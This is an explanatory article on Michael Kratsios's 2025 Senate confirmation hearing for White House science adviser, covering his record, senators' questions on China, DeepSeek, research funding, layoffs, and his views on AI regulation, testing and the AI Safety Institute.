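# Michael Kratsios's 2025 Senate Confirmation Hearing and American AI Policy

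## What was the hearing, and what had already been decided before it?

On February 25, 2025, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a confirmation hearing for Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's nominee to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP advises the president on science and technology and coordinates related policy across federal agencies. In his first five weeks back in office, Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and told his staff to write a plan for future AI policy. Kratsios was to help write the plan, which the White House published that July as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the AI Action Plan).

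Kratsios shared the session with Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), it ran from 10:01 a.m. to 12:15 p.m. A good part of that time went to Meador, especially to whether the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Kratsios no questions at the hearing but later sent him 21 in writing. In all, 12 senators sent Kratsios 100 numbered questions. They had until Thursday, February 27 to submit them, and he had until Monday, March 3 to reply. The tight deadline may help explain why many of his answers are short and some repeat each other word for word.

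### What an OSTP director can do

The job carries less direct power than the title might suggest. Kratsios told Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OSTP's role is to convene and coordinate. His examples were all of work that other agencies do: basic research funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), applied work at the Energy Department's laboratories, and standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The director brings such agencies together through the National Science and Technology Council and writes an annual memorandum on research priorities with the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. That memorandum can matter; Kratsios credited the priorities he set in Trump's first term with a doubling of federal research spending on AI and quantum technology.

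An OSTP director cannot regulate companies or hire and fire staff at other agencies. The director also cannot set a research budget alone, since the president proposes budgets through OMB and Congress appropriates the money. When Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked in writing whether he would oppose the reported firing of AI experts at NIST, Kratsios replied that the OSTP director cannot hire or fire at other agencies. When Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked whether he would rule out a 66 percent cut to NSF, he deferred to the president and OMB.

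Both replies describe the office correctly, but they let him avoid the question of what he would advise, which an adviser can always answer. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to get him to speak up for NSF and told him his answer "sounded more like a politician than a science guy."

The office is also small. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that it had just 35 staff in July 2017, compared with 135 under the previous administration. Kratsios replied that its limited budget makes it depend on outside people, such as fellows and staff on loan from other agencies.

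### The plan he had already been assigned

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden AI order) on October 30, 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes it as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI systems. For example, developers of the most powerful models had to report to the government on their training and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legislative notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. AI Law Wiki mistakenly attributes the revocation to an order Trump signed three days later, which already refers to the Biden AI order as revoked.

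In the January 2025 AI order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden AI order. If they found that an action was an obstacle to the new policy, the agency concerned was to suspend, revise or rescind it, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Much of what agencies had built on Biden's order was still awaiting this review on the day of the hearing, so his AI policy remained unsettled.

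Trump put three officials in charge of both the plan and the review: the assistant to the president for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto (the investor David Sacks), and the national security adviser. Kratsios held the first post, which does not need a Senate vote, and he had told the committee in his questionnaire that Trump had already appointed him to it. Formally, a Senate defeat would have kept him from becoming OSTP director but not necessarily from helping to write the plan. Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, treated his role in the plan as settled and called him one of the "chief architects" of the document, which was due July 22.

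This shaped the testimony. Kratsios said he looked forward to working on the plan "if confirmed", and in his written answers he repeatedly used it as a reason not to commit himself. In 12 of his 21 replies to Markey, he noted that the president had directed the OSTP director and the national security adviser to develop a plan, and he usually added little else. His reticence was defensible, because the White House was still collecting public comments on the plan, as Axios reported that day, and announcing its contents would have made that exercise pointless. But Kratsios would himself be developing the plan as OSTP director, and senators learned little from these replies about what he thought.

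NIST, one of two other bodies that came up repeatedly, is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It does not regulate. Its role in AI policy dates from Trump's first term, when he called on it to lead work on AI standards. Congress wrote the wider AI initiative into law in 2020, and NIST later published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

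The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced AI models, and Vice President Kamala Harris unveiled it in London. Revoking the Biden AI order did not close the institute, but its future was uncertain at the time of the hearing. Axios reported that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group behind many of that winter's federal layoffs, had already affected NIST's AI safety teams. The Trump administration renamed the institute later in 2025.

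### From Thiel Capital to Scale AI

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics. From 2010 to 2017 he worked mostly at investment firms belonging to the technology billionaire Peter Thiel, ending as chief of staff at Thiel Capital. He joined OSTP in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and the Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer by unanimous consent in 2019. Nextgov's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office* (2025) describes him as OSTP's de facto head in that period.

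He helped develop the executive order on American leadership in AI that Trump signed in February 2019 (the 2019 AI order), which Kratsios told the committee was the first by any president on the subject. As he described it, the order rested on four efforts:

- leading the world in AI research and development
- regulating in a way that lets American AI companies grow
- preparing workers for the technology
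- working with like-minded countries so that American AI becomes the world's default

He gave versions of this list several times at the hearing, and *Kratsios and Meador Confirmation Hearing Focuses on AI, Spectrum and Big Tech* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that he built many of his answers on the same four themes. Senators could have learned a good deal from the old order about how he would approach the new plan.

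In the same period he led American technology work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. He helped shape the OECD AI principles, which he called the first AI policy guidelines agreed between governments. He also worked on a 2020 order that required federal agencies to publish lists of how they use AI. In 2020 and 2021 he was the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering and oversaw a research budget of about $60 billion.

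In March 2021 he became managing director of Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data for training AI models. His questionnaire is inconsistent about when he left. He listed the job as lasting from 2021 to 2025, but in the section on conflicts of interest he wrote twice that he had left on January 17, 2024. He almost certainly meant January 17, 2025, the last Friday before Trump's inauguration, because he also wrote that he had worked at Scale for the past four years. Axios still called him Scale's managing director on the day of the hearing, and Akin Gump wrote three days later that he "currently works" there. Both were probably a few weeks out of date, since he had told the committee that he was no longer an employee. The year matters because, on the likelier date, he left a large AI company less than six weeks before senators questioned him about AI policy.

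Kratsios still held shares and options in Scale AI, along with bitcoin and ethereum. He promised to sell all of them if confirmed and to follow the recusal rules in his ethics agreement.

In her written questions, Cantwell asked what Kratsios had done to ensure fair pay and safety for the people who do Scale's labeling, independent contractors often known as taskers. She cited an August 2023 *Washington Post* report that Scale had delayed or canceled payments to workers in the Philippines and often paid below the minimum wage. She also cited American lawsuits alleging that Scale misclassified workers to withhold pay and benefits and, in one case, that it had some of them view images of murders and assaults on children without proper safeguards. Former workers had also complained to her office.

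Kratsios answered both questions by saying that he did not work on the part of the business that dealt with taskers, whom Scale calls contributors. When asked whether he would press for fair standards for AI workers in future, he said he was committed to policies that protect them.

This may well be an accurate account of his duties, and nothing in the hearing record directly contradicts it, but it is hard to reconcile with how he described the same job in the questionnaire. There, describing his experience running large organizations, he wrote that his role at Scale had required overseeing "complex operational and strategic decisions" and managing large budgets. He did not say whether he had known of the complaints or thought them justified. He had also disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action, filed in December 2024, in which contractors sued one of his former employers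 under California labor law. He did not name the employer, but the description matches the suits against Scale that Cantwell raised.

### Support and the votes

None of this put his confirmation at risk. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, entered 17 letters of support for the two nominees. One came from a group of founders, investors and technologists that included Garry Tan of the startup investor Y Combinator, Dylan Field of the design software company Figma, and Jennifer Pahlka, a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama. Another signatory was Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, an AI company that publicly emphasizes safety more than most of its competitors. Clark was one of dozens of signatories, most of whom had no particular connection to AI safety, so his signature is better evidence that Kratsios had few opponents in the industry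 than that Anthropic shared his views.

University groups, including the Association of American Universities, also wrote in support, as did trade associations for the chip, software and wireless industries. Not every supporter was independent of Kratsios. The trade associations' joint letter was also signed by the head of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose board had included Kratsios since 2023.

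The Senate Commerce Committee approved Kratsios 24 to 4 on March 12, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate*, a notice from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. The full Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 on March 25, with Alex Padilla of California absent (Congressional Record, 2025, vote number 139). The White House's *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025) gives the same count.

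All 53 Republicans voted for him, as did 20 Democrats and the independent Angus King (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). That fell well short of the unanimous consent he received in 2019, but so many Democratic votes were unusual in the spring of 2025. On the same day, the Senate confirmed Jay Bhattacharya to run the National Institutes of Health by 53 to 47, along party lines (Zhang, 2025).

Cantwell voted for Kratsios, but five of the committee's 13 Democrats voted no on the floor: Markey, Schatz, Gary Peters, Andy Kim and Lisa Blunt Rochester. Only four senators had opposed him in committee, so at least one of the five turned against him in the two weeks between the votes.

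## What did Kratsios mean by American dominance, and how did he propose to stay ahead of China?

Kratsios opened with a short prepared text, *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (2025). He told the committee that the United States has been at the forefront of science and technology for a century, and he credited breakthroughs such as the splitting of the atom, the moon landing, the transistor and the integrated circuit with unprecedented prosperity. He said other countries now want that position, above all China, which he called America's preeminent geopolitical rival and its most formidable scientific competitor. In his view, whoever leads in AI, quantum technology, nuclear technology and other critical fields will define the future global order. He concluded that the US can lead for another century only by doubling down on its free-market approach to discovery, which combines the strengths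 of government, industry and academia.

The statement does not explain how a lead in technology lets a country shape the global order. Sullivan gave the clearest account in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, in a written question. He recalled that the Chinese Communist Party had used cheap financing to spread equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, through networks around the world, where it could be used for espionage or sabotage. He expected the party to do the same with Chinese language models, which other governments might use to run their tax, health care and benefit services. Kratsios wanted to make American AI the world's default instead, a goal he repeated to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican.

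### Dominance and leadership

The strongest language in Kratsios's statement was a quotation from Trump, who called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The line comes from Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), which set up a panel of outside advisers. Kratsios's statement follows the order closely in other places too. Both describe a new frontier of scientific discovery, and Kratsios wrote of the global order where Trump's order refers to the global balance of power.

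In his own words, Kratsios mostly spoke of "leadership." Apart from stock phrases such as "energy dominance," he used the stronger word, "dominance," only once at the hearing, when he told John Curtis, a Utah Republican, that large language models represent American dominance in their field. News headlines used both words, as in Bloomberg Law's *AI Dominance Will Drive Trump Tech, Science Agenda, Nominee Says* (2025) and Nextgov's *OSTP director nominee promises to center 'American leadership' in emerging tech work*.

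Kratsios came closest to defining dominance in a written answer to Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, who had asked him to define "aerospace dominance." He replied that it entails "sustained leadership in technology, manufacturing, and operational capabilities." If he meant the same thing in AI, dominance is just a lasting lead in developing, manufacturing, and using the technology. In written answers he also promised to keep America the "unchallenged leader" in technology, and by September 2025, in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2025), he was speaking of "American AI dominance" himself, so his choice of words doesn't suggest much distance from Trump.

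"Unchallenged" means more than "leading," since a country can lead with a rival close behind. Kratsios never told the committee how large a lead would be enough or how to measure it. Later in 2025, he gave Fox News a rough comparison of the two countries' chips, models and applications. He said the US was ahead on all three but China was catching up at an accelerating speed, so by his account the US was leading but not unchallenged.

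### Four tasks for government

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked what role government should play in keeping the US ahead. Kratsios answered with the four themes of the 2019 AI order, and this time he gave some of his reasons. He said government should pay for early-stage research because companies do not yet have an incentive to fund it. Its main job in regulation is to remove barriers to innovation. It should train both the scientists who will make the next discoveries and the workers who will use them. Abroad, it should work with allies and push back when the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own technology.

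Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised China's aggressiveness in the bodies that set technical standards. Kratsios agreed that the US should be the one setting them, for quantum technology as well as AI.

Kratsios added to the list when Curtis asked what it would mean for national security if China led in emerging technologies. He argued that to keep its lead, America must have the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use the technologies in which it is ahead, such as language models, but he did not describe what would happen if China led. It "would be a shame," he said, to lead in these technologies without fielding them to support troops. This is a separate point because a country can have the best AI companies and still have a military that is slow to adopt what they make. He gave no examples of what soldiers or analysts would do with the models, and Curtis did not ask about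 the risks of relying on them.

### DeepSeek

Much of the senators' worry about China came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It released a large language model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering.

The company described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental version of the model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewarded correct answers without showing the model how people solve such problems. During training, that version's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then used human-style examples and further training to make R1's answers easier to read and the model more useful for other tasks.

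R1 reasoned about as well as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, under a license that lets almost anyone use them. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell nearly 17 percent, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

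The low reported cost caused as much alarm as the performance. Schmitt called DeepSeek a wake-up call but said there was "no way they did it for $6 million." The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers less than many people assumed. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time used in V3's final training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The company stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

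For that final run, the number is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million hours of computing, close to what DeepSeek reported. So Schmitt was probably right if he meant the whole cost of developing the model, but probably wrong if he meant the training run. There is better support for his broader point that DeepSeek had shattered, "to some degree," American assumptions about the size of the lead.

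Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, also brought up DeepSeek, mainly out of concern for the security of users' data. Kratsios did not mention the company in his reply to either senator.

### Promote and protect

Schmitt then asked what the biggest obstacle to American leadership was. Kratsios said it was the difficulty of carrying out a "promote and protect" strategy, which means supporting American technology while keeping key parts of it from rivals. His example of protection was export controls on high-end chips. If the government does not enforce them and Chinese buyers still get the chips, he said, "you are not actually protecting well." On promotion, he said research money does little good unless it goes to the biggest and hardest problems. "I think the strategy is there," he told Schmitt, but it still had to be carried out.

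This is sensible, and few senators of either party would disagree, but it assumes that the rules themselves are good enough. DeepSeek is a reason to doubt that. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 American export limits. Selling H800s in China was legal until Washington tightened the rules in 2023, so even perfect enforcement of the original rules would not have kept them out. Kratsios did not tell the committee whether he wanted tighter controls or only better enforcement of the existing ones.

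His two aims can also conflict, because companies have to sell American AI widely to make it the world's default, but the government has to stop some of those sales to protect it. Kratsios promised Sullivan a coordinated strategy for exporting "strategically important American technology," but he did not explain which chips or models he would sell to whom, and the administration had to work that out later.

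On the promotion side, Kratsios wanted the US to make advanced chips at home as well as design them. Young had been the lead Republican on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and authorized more money for research. He asked Kratsios to commit to honoring the agreements the government had signed with chipmakers. Kratsios left the specific agreements to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but backed the goal of bringing high-end chip production back to the US.

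Kratsios's concern with protection extended beyond chips to academic research and biological data. When Moran asked about Chinese programs that recruit American academics, Kratsios replied that they may pose serious national security risks. He favored more transparency about foreign money in universities, without excessive burdens on legitimate research. He also warned Young that some of China's largest biotechnology companies were trying to "hoover up" as much biological data as possible.

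Kratsios spoke more mildly at the hearing than he did once in office. When he restated the strategy in Austin that April, he blamed China's rise on "decades of feckless American leaders" (The Washington Times, 2025).

### Free markets and government money

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the country was spending enough on basic science. Kratsios answered that federal research funding had generally grown since the 1950s. He said the government paid for most American research around the time of World War II but no longer does, because private funding has grown so much. He thought this was good for the country, since some of the greatest innovations now come from companies.

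Kim pointed out that China was increasing its spending on basic research at double-digit rates. He put the American government's share of funding at about 40 percent and the private sector's at 37 percent, and asked whether that was the right balance. Kratsios declined to specify a balance. He argued that authoritarian governments put too much money into the wrong things and too little into the right ones, and that it is a mistake to think anyone can "be God for the day" and allocate it correctly. He credited America's lead in chips and algorithms to leaving more of these decisions to the market.

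Kim replied that the triumphs in Kratsios's opening statement had depended heavily on government research money or government purchases. The history mostly supports Kim. The atomic bomb and the moon landing were government programs from start to finish. The transistor fits his case less well, because it came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a private telephone company. Private firms also invented the microchip, though, as Kim noted, the government was an important early customer. A month later, in his *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025), Trump supported Kim's argument, presumably without meaning to, when he credited the last century's progress to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the internet, all of which began with federal money.

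Kratsios and Kim disagreed less than they seemed to. Kratsios had just told Moreno that government must fund research that companies will not, and Kim was not asking for a planned economy. But the argument about misallocation doesn't help much in deciding how much the US should spend. It applies more to a state that directs all research centrally than to NSF, which mostly chooses among proposals that scientists write and other scientists review. Kratsios was also proud of having steered federal money toward AI and quantum technology in Trump's first term, which was itself a bet on the right things to fund. And the Chinese advance that most alarmed the committee came from a company that grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer.

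### The possible cut to NSF

Democrats asked how this fit with reports that the administration might cut NSF's budget by as much as two-thirds. Kratsios deferred to the president and OMB. He also told Baldwin that the amount of funding matters "in some sense," but that how agencies spend it matters more. He added that even when budgets were tight in the first term, he had tried to direct funds to the areas most critical for future prosperity.

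Cantwell worried that Kratsios would praise NSF at the hearing and later let the White House "take a meat cleaver" to it. She asked in writing whether cutting it by two-thirds would further American leadership in emerging technologies. He answered that the administration had not yet made a budget request. She also asked him to commit to protecting NSF from indiscriminate cuts, and he pointed out that it had received record funding while he was chief technology officer. That is a fair point, but Congress appropriates the money and deserves much of the credit. Klobuchar asked him to commit to the research funding levels that Congress had authorized. He promised only to raise the importance of research in the budget discussions.

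Kratsios gave his most supportive answer on the subject to Sullivan, a Republican, who asked in writing how OSTP would support the mathematics, physics and other basic science on which AI depends. Kratsios replied that he would "champion support for fundamental science at agencies like NSF and DOE," the Department of Energy, but again gave no number.

The Democrats' case rests on the size of the potential cut. Better priorities can make up for a modest cut, but it is hard to see how they could make up for losing two-thirds of the money, especially while China is spending more. Cantwell wrote that universities, including part of the University of Washington, were already pausing offers to doctoral students. Kratsios's defense is that his office has limited power and that there was no formal proposal yet. Both points are true, and a nominee who publicly opposed the president's budget before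 joining the White House might not have had much influence there. But he could have told Cantwell that a cut of that size would hurt American leadership without promising to prevent it.

### The dismissals of federal scientists

Zhang (2025) reports in *OSTP Director Nominee Talks Federal Layoffs and R&D Strategy* that the administration dismissed thousands of employees at science agencies in the two weeks before the hearing, including about 10 percent of NSF's workforce. NIST was also expecting cuts, after some probationary employees heard that they would lose their jobs.

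Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether losing so much technical talent risked giving ground to China. Kratsios called it natural and logical for a new administration to assess the team it has. He added that, from what he had seen, the cuts were broad and did not single out science and technology.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios how he would advise Trump to reverse course. Kratsios again said that a new president may reasonably evaluate his team and make changes to achieve his campaign goals. Peters objected that there was no evidence of any evaluation. The government had dismissed people because they were on probation, a status that also applies to recently promoted employees, so it was firing some people just after rewarding them for outstanding work. When Peters pressed him to say that such firings do not work in science, Kratsios promised to stress the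 importance of scientific advice if he became involved.

A president has a legitimate claim to reshape the executive branch, and Kratsios was not yet in a position to know how agencies had chosen whom to dismiss. But his defense assumed that an evaluation had taken place, and Peters had given a specific reason to think it had not. Kratsios's point that the cuts were not aimed at science is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because an agency loses the same expertise whether or not its specialists were the target.

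In a statement the next day, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, still found Kratsios's words and record encouraging. But it said the country could not do without federal research money, a growing supply of scientists and expert advice to policymakers.

NIST was the hardest case for Kratsios. Klobuchar asked in writing how the government could keep up with AI if it fired the experts it had just hired there. Kratsios replied that OSTP does not control hiring, and he promised to expand AI expertise in the US and to use "all resources—federal and nonfederal." He seemed to imply, without quite arguing it, that American leadership depends on the country's total talent and not on how much of it works for the government. That may be true of building AI models, but it is less convincing for testing them on the public's behalf, which Kratsios himself wanted NIST to support.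 When Schatz asked whether he would push for NIST to hire or rehire AI experts, he promised only to assess whether the agency had the expertise it needed.

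## What did he say about regulation, Biden's AI policy and AI safety?

Cruz told Kratsios that the first Trump administration had wanted NIST to develop basic measurement standards for AI, and accused the Biden administration of misusing its authority to write standards for "supposed" risks such as bias and misinformation. He said testing standards became "a Trojan horse for progressive social policies." He asked how Biden had departed from the strategy Kratsios put in place, and how Trump would build on it.

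Kratsios answered that each agency's part in an AI strategy should fit its mission, and that NIST should concentrate on measurement science, where it has a long bipartisan history. He did not discuss Biden. He repeated a word from Cruz's question when he said agencies should work to their strengths "rather than deviating" from them, which a sympathetic listener could take as mild agreement. But he did not say who had deviated or how, and Zhang reported the next day that he had not responded to the accusation.

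He had reasons not to endorse it. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, his testimony to a House hearing on AI risk, Kratsios (2023) had pointed out that the 2020 AI law, which Trump's first-term policies had inspired, instructed NIST to develop its AI Risk Management Framework. At the same hearing, Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, called the framework smart in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (Lucas, 2023). He complained instead that the Biden White House was issuing reports, bills of rights and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly."

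Cruz had better evidence for a narrower point, since Harris did list bias, discrimination and disinformation among AI's threats when she unveiled the AI Safety Institute. Sullivan complained about this in a written question. Whether that list amounts to a Trojan horse depends on whether the government should test for such things.

### What measurement can settle

Measurement science is the study of how to measure something reliably, in this case the abilities and flaws of AI models. NIST's list of its AI work includes developing benchmarks and metrics and researching what AI systems can and cannot do. The list also includes contributing to AI policy, so NIST describes its job a little more broadly than Kratsios did to Cruz.

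Suppose testers want to know whether a language model helps people carry out cyberattacks. They build a copy of a company's network on isolated computers and recruit 100 people with ordinary programming skills. Fifty may use the model and the web, and the other fifty only the web. Each person has a day to steal a particular file. If 20 of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 without it, the model seems to have raised the success rate from 20 to 40 percent.

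With groups this small, luck could explain much of the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true gain is about 2 to 38 percentage points. With four times as many people and the same success rates, it would narrow to about 11 to 29 points. A larger study could still mislead, because the practice network may be easier to break into than a real one, or the participants may be bad at getting useful help from the model. Much of measurement science is finding and reducing errors like these.

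Even if the testers knew that the gain was exactly 20 points, they could not tell the company whether to release the model. That decision depends on how much damage the extra attacks would do, how much the model also helps defenders, whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and how much risk people should have to accept in return for the benefits. The last of these is a policy choice that testing cannot settle.

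Deciding what to test is also a policy choice, and Cruz's complaint was about that choice. Testers can measure some kinds of bias, for example by comparing how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of people. Misinformation is harder to measure because testers first have to agree on what is true. Telling NIST to stick to measurement therefore does not settle whether it should measure bias, and Kratsios did not tell Cruz his view on that question.

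Kratsios was more forthcoming with Rosen, who was worried about DeepSeek. She asked how he would work with companies to make sure AI models meet minimum security requirements, so that they do not expose users' private data. Kratsios said one of the most important things the government can do is support the measurement science needed to test and evaluate models, and that NIST is a great place to do it. He recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Senate two years earlier that the methods for evaluating models properly did not yet exist. He said that once NIST had done that work, people could test models for the problems Rosen described.

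This is a commitment to one part of AI safety, and he repeated it in writing. When Sullivan asked what the government's current priority in AI research should be, Kratsios's only example was the measurement science behind testing large language models. But Rosen had asked about minimum requirements, and Kratsios did not say whether he wanted any. A test can show that a model leaks data, but it takes a rule, a contract or a lawsuit to make the developer fix it. He also did not answer her other question, about how Congress should treat models from hostile countries.

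### Rules for companies

Sullivan also wrote that the Biden AI order had created uncertainty about how the government might regulate generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material. He asked how to keep guidance to industry focused on risk. Kratsios again did not address the criticism of Biden, but promised to coordinate a "use-case and sector-specific, risk-based policy approach," almost exactly the phrase he had used in the House in 2023.

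Under this approach, the agency that already oversees an industry also regulates AI there, with stricter rules where more could go wrong. In 2023, for example, Kratsios said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should test AI that helps diagnose disease more stringently than anyone tests an algorithm that recommends movies. The approach draws on the FDA's knowledge of medicine and spares the makers of harmless products from rules meant for dangerous ones. It is weaker for general-purpose language models, which don't belong to any one sector. Hospitals, banks and criminals can all use the same model, and no industry regulator is responsible for the model itself.

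John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, asked broader questions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025). Kratsios replied that he wanted to balance protecting consumers with letting innovation thrive. He also agreed to work with the committee on a "light-touch, pro-innovation" legislative framework, adding that it should ensure public trust in AI as well as American leadership.

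Thune put the same questions to Meador, who endorsed the principles of a speech Vice President JD Vance had given at an AI summit in Paris two weeks earlier. Cruz had praised that speech for warning against premature regulation of the kind he saw in Europe. Kratsios did not mention Vance, though he could have endorsed the same principles with no obvious downside.

After bringing up California's car standards, Moreno asked whether it made sense for the federal government to set one standard for the whole country. Kratsios agreed and gave privacy as an example, saying that without a federal law, the states create a patchwork that is not best for industry or consumers. He also agreed that companies invest more when they can predict the rules.

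Neither man mentioned state AI laws, so this exchange is weak evidence that Kratsios already wanted Congress to override them, though it does show how he would probably argue for it. He blamed the privacy patchwork on Congress's failure to pass a law. If the same is true of AI, the natural remedy is a federal law that protects people, which opponents of state rules might not like. Blocking state laws without passing a federal one would remove the states' protections without replacing them.

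Cantwell, who had introduced a bill on standards and testing for the most advanced AI models, asked in writing whether he supported developing such standards and tests. "Yes, in general," he replied, as long as the framework did not impose "excessive regulatory burdens." That is his clearest statement in favor of testing the most powerful systems. His answer leaves out who would do the testing, whether companies could refuse, and what would happen if a model did badly. These are the main points of disagreement, since hardly anyone opposes testing in general or favors excessive burdens.

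Klobuchar described a bill she had written with Thune to improve testing of AI systems used in decisions about critical infrastructure. Kratsios did not comment on the bill. He said clear and robust standards are essential for companies to adopt AI widely, as long as they are "not overly burdensome." He sent Schatz nearly the same answer without that condition, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). The difference may just be careless copying.

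Kratsios gave the clearest reason for these answers in his reply to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. He wrote that research will not lead people to adopt AI if they do not trust it. He therefore wanted more technical standards and "non-regulatory guidance," which describes good practice without requiring companies to follow it. He also told Hickenlooper that he saw no inherent tradeoff between advancing AI and making it secure. In his questionnaire, he had similarly argued that deregulation would encourage testing and, along with "responsible oversight," build public trust.

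This makes a lot of sense, because hospitals and banks are more likely to buy a system if they have good evidence that it works. But trust is an unreliable guide to safety, because people can trust a dangerous product or distrust a safe one. A model can also harm people who never chose to use it, for example by helping attackers carry out a cyberattack, even if the company's customers are satisfied. Schatz asked Kratsios to commit to prioritizing public safety and consumer protection. Kratsios called them "important considerations" and said he would support efforts to assess how to fit them into policies that further innovation and growth.

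### Lists of government AI uses

Peters asked Kratsios whether he still agreed with the 2020 order that required agencies to list their AI uses and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Kratsios said the lists were very important for the public as well as the White House, and he credited the Biden administration with continuing them. He did not credit that administration on AI at any other point in the hearing.

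Kratsios suggested that agencies change the lists to pick out the "high impact" uses, because so many officials now use AI that the lists could fill up with trivial entries, such as an assistant built into a web browser. Peters asked whether he meant levels of risk, since an autonomous weapon is much riskier than software that predicts when a truck will need repairs. Kratsios at first said yes, then said impact was probably a better way to divide the uses than risk. By impact he meant the difference an application makes to the services an agency provides.

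Peters asked Kratsios in a written follow-up how he would identify a high-impact use. Kratsios suggested looking at the number of people or resources affected, the size of the benefit, the project's feasibility, and its fit with the agency's mission. These are good criteria for choosing which projects to fund, but none of them directly concerns harm. Counting the people affected would catch some dangerous systems, but only the large ones. A system that wrongly flags a few hundred people for fraud could rank low on all four criteria, though a civil rights lawyer would expect to find it on a list of high-impact uses.

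Two of Markey's written questions tested this support for openness. He cited reports that officials were using AI to decide which programs to cut and which federal workers to lay off, and asked Kratsios to commit to disclosing such uses. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with them and looked forward to learning more. He could have said that such uses belong on the public lists he had just defended, even if he knew nothing about the reports.

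### The AI Safety Institute

Kratsios did not use the word "safety" in any of his spoken answers at the hearing. The AI Safety Institute came up only in the written questions that the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the transcript.

Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked whether Congress should make the institute an independent evaluator that tests American and foreign models for security threats, political bias and censorship, and also have it promote exports. He then asked for Kratsios's overall vision for the institute. Kratsios answered both questions in nearly the same way, saying he would work with the Commerce Department and others to "better assess" the institute and help determine its best path forward.

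Kratsios's reply hardly offered a vision for the institute, though he did not call for closing it. Sheehy's proposal is more revealing because Cruz, from the same party, had objected to the government testing AI for bias, while Sheehy wanted an agency to test it for political bias. Either senator could accept Kratsios's line about sticking to measurement, so it was a safe answer that gave little indication of what the institute would do.

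### Bias and the answers to Markey

Kratsios referred Markey to the coming AI Action Plan in 12 replies, including those on bias. Markey asked whether biased and discriminatory AI is a problem, and what Kratsios would do about it in areas such as health care and criminal justice. He also asked whether companies must check their algorithms for discrimination before and after releasing them. On that last question, Kratsios added that testing and evaluation are "key components of any AI strategy," but he did not say that companies must do either. He also would not commit to keeping NIST's long-running tests of facial recognition software, even though they are a clear example of the measurement science he had praised to Cruz.

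Blunt Rochester asked almost the same thing, whether he believed AI systems are biased, and got an answer. Kratsios wrote that they can produce "inconsistent results" because of flawed design or unrepresentative training data, and that engineers should design each system properly for its use. He avoided the word "bias" and skipped her question about whether he would devote resources to the problem. Still, his answer reasonably summarizes two of the main technical causes, and it shows that the unfinished plan did not prevent him from discussing the subject.

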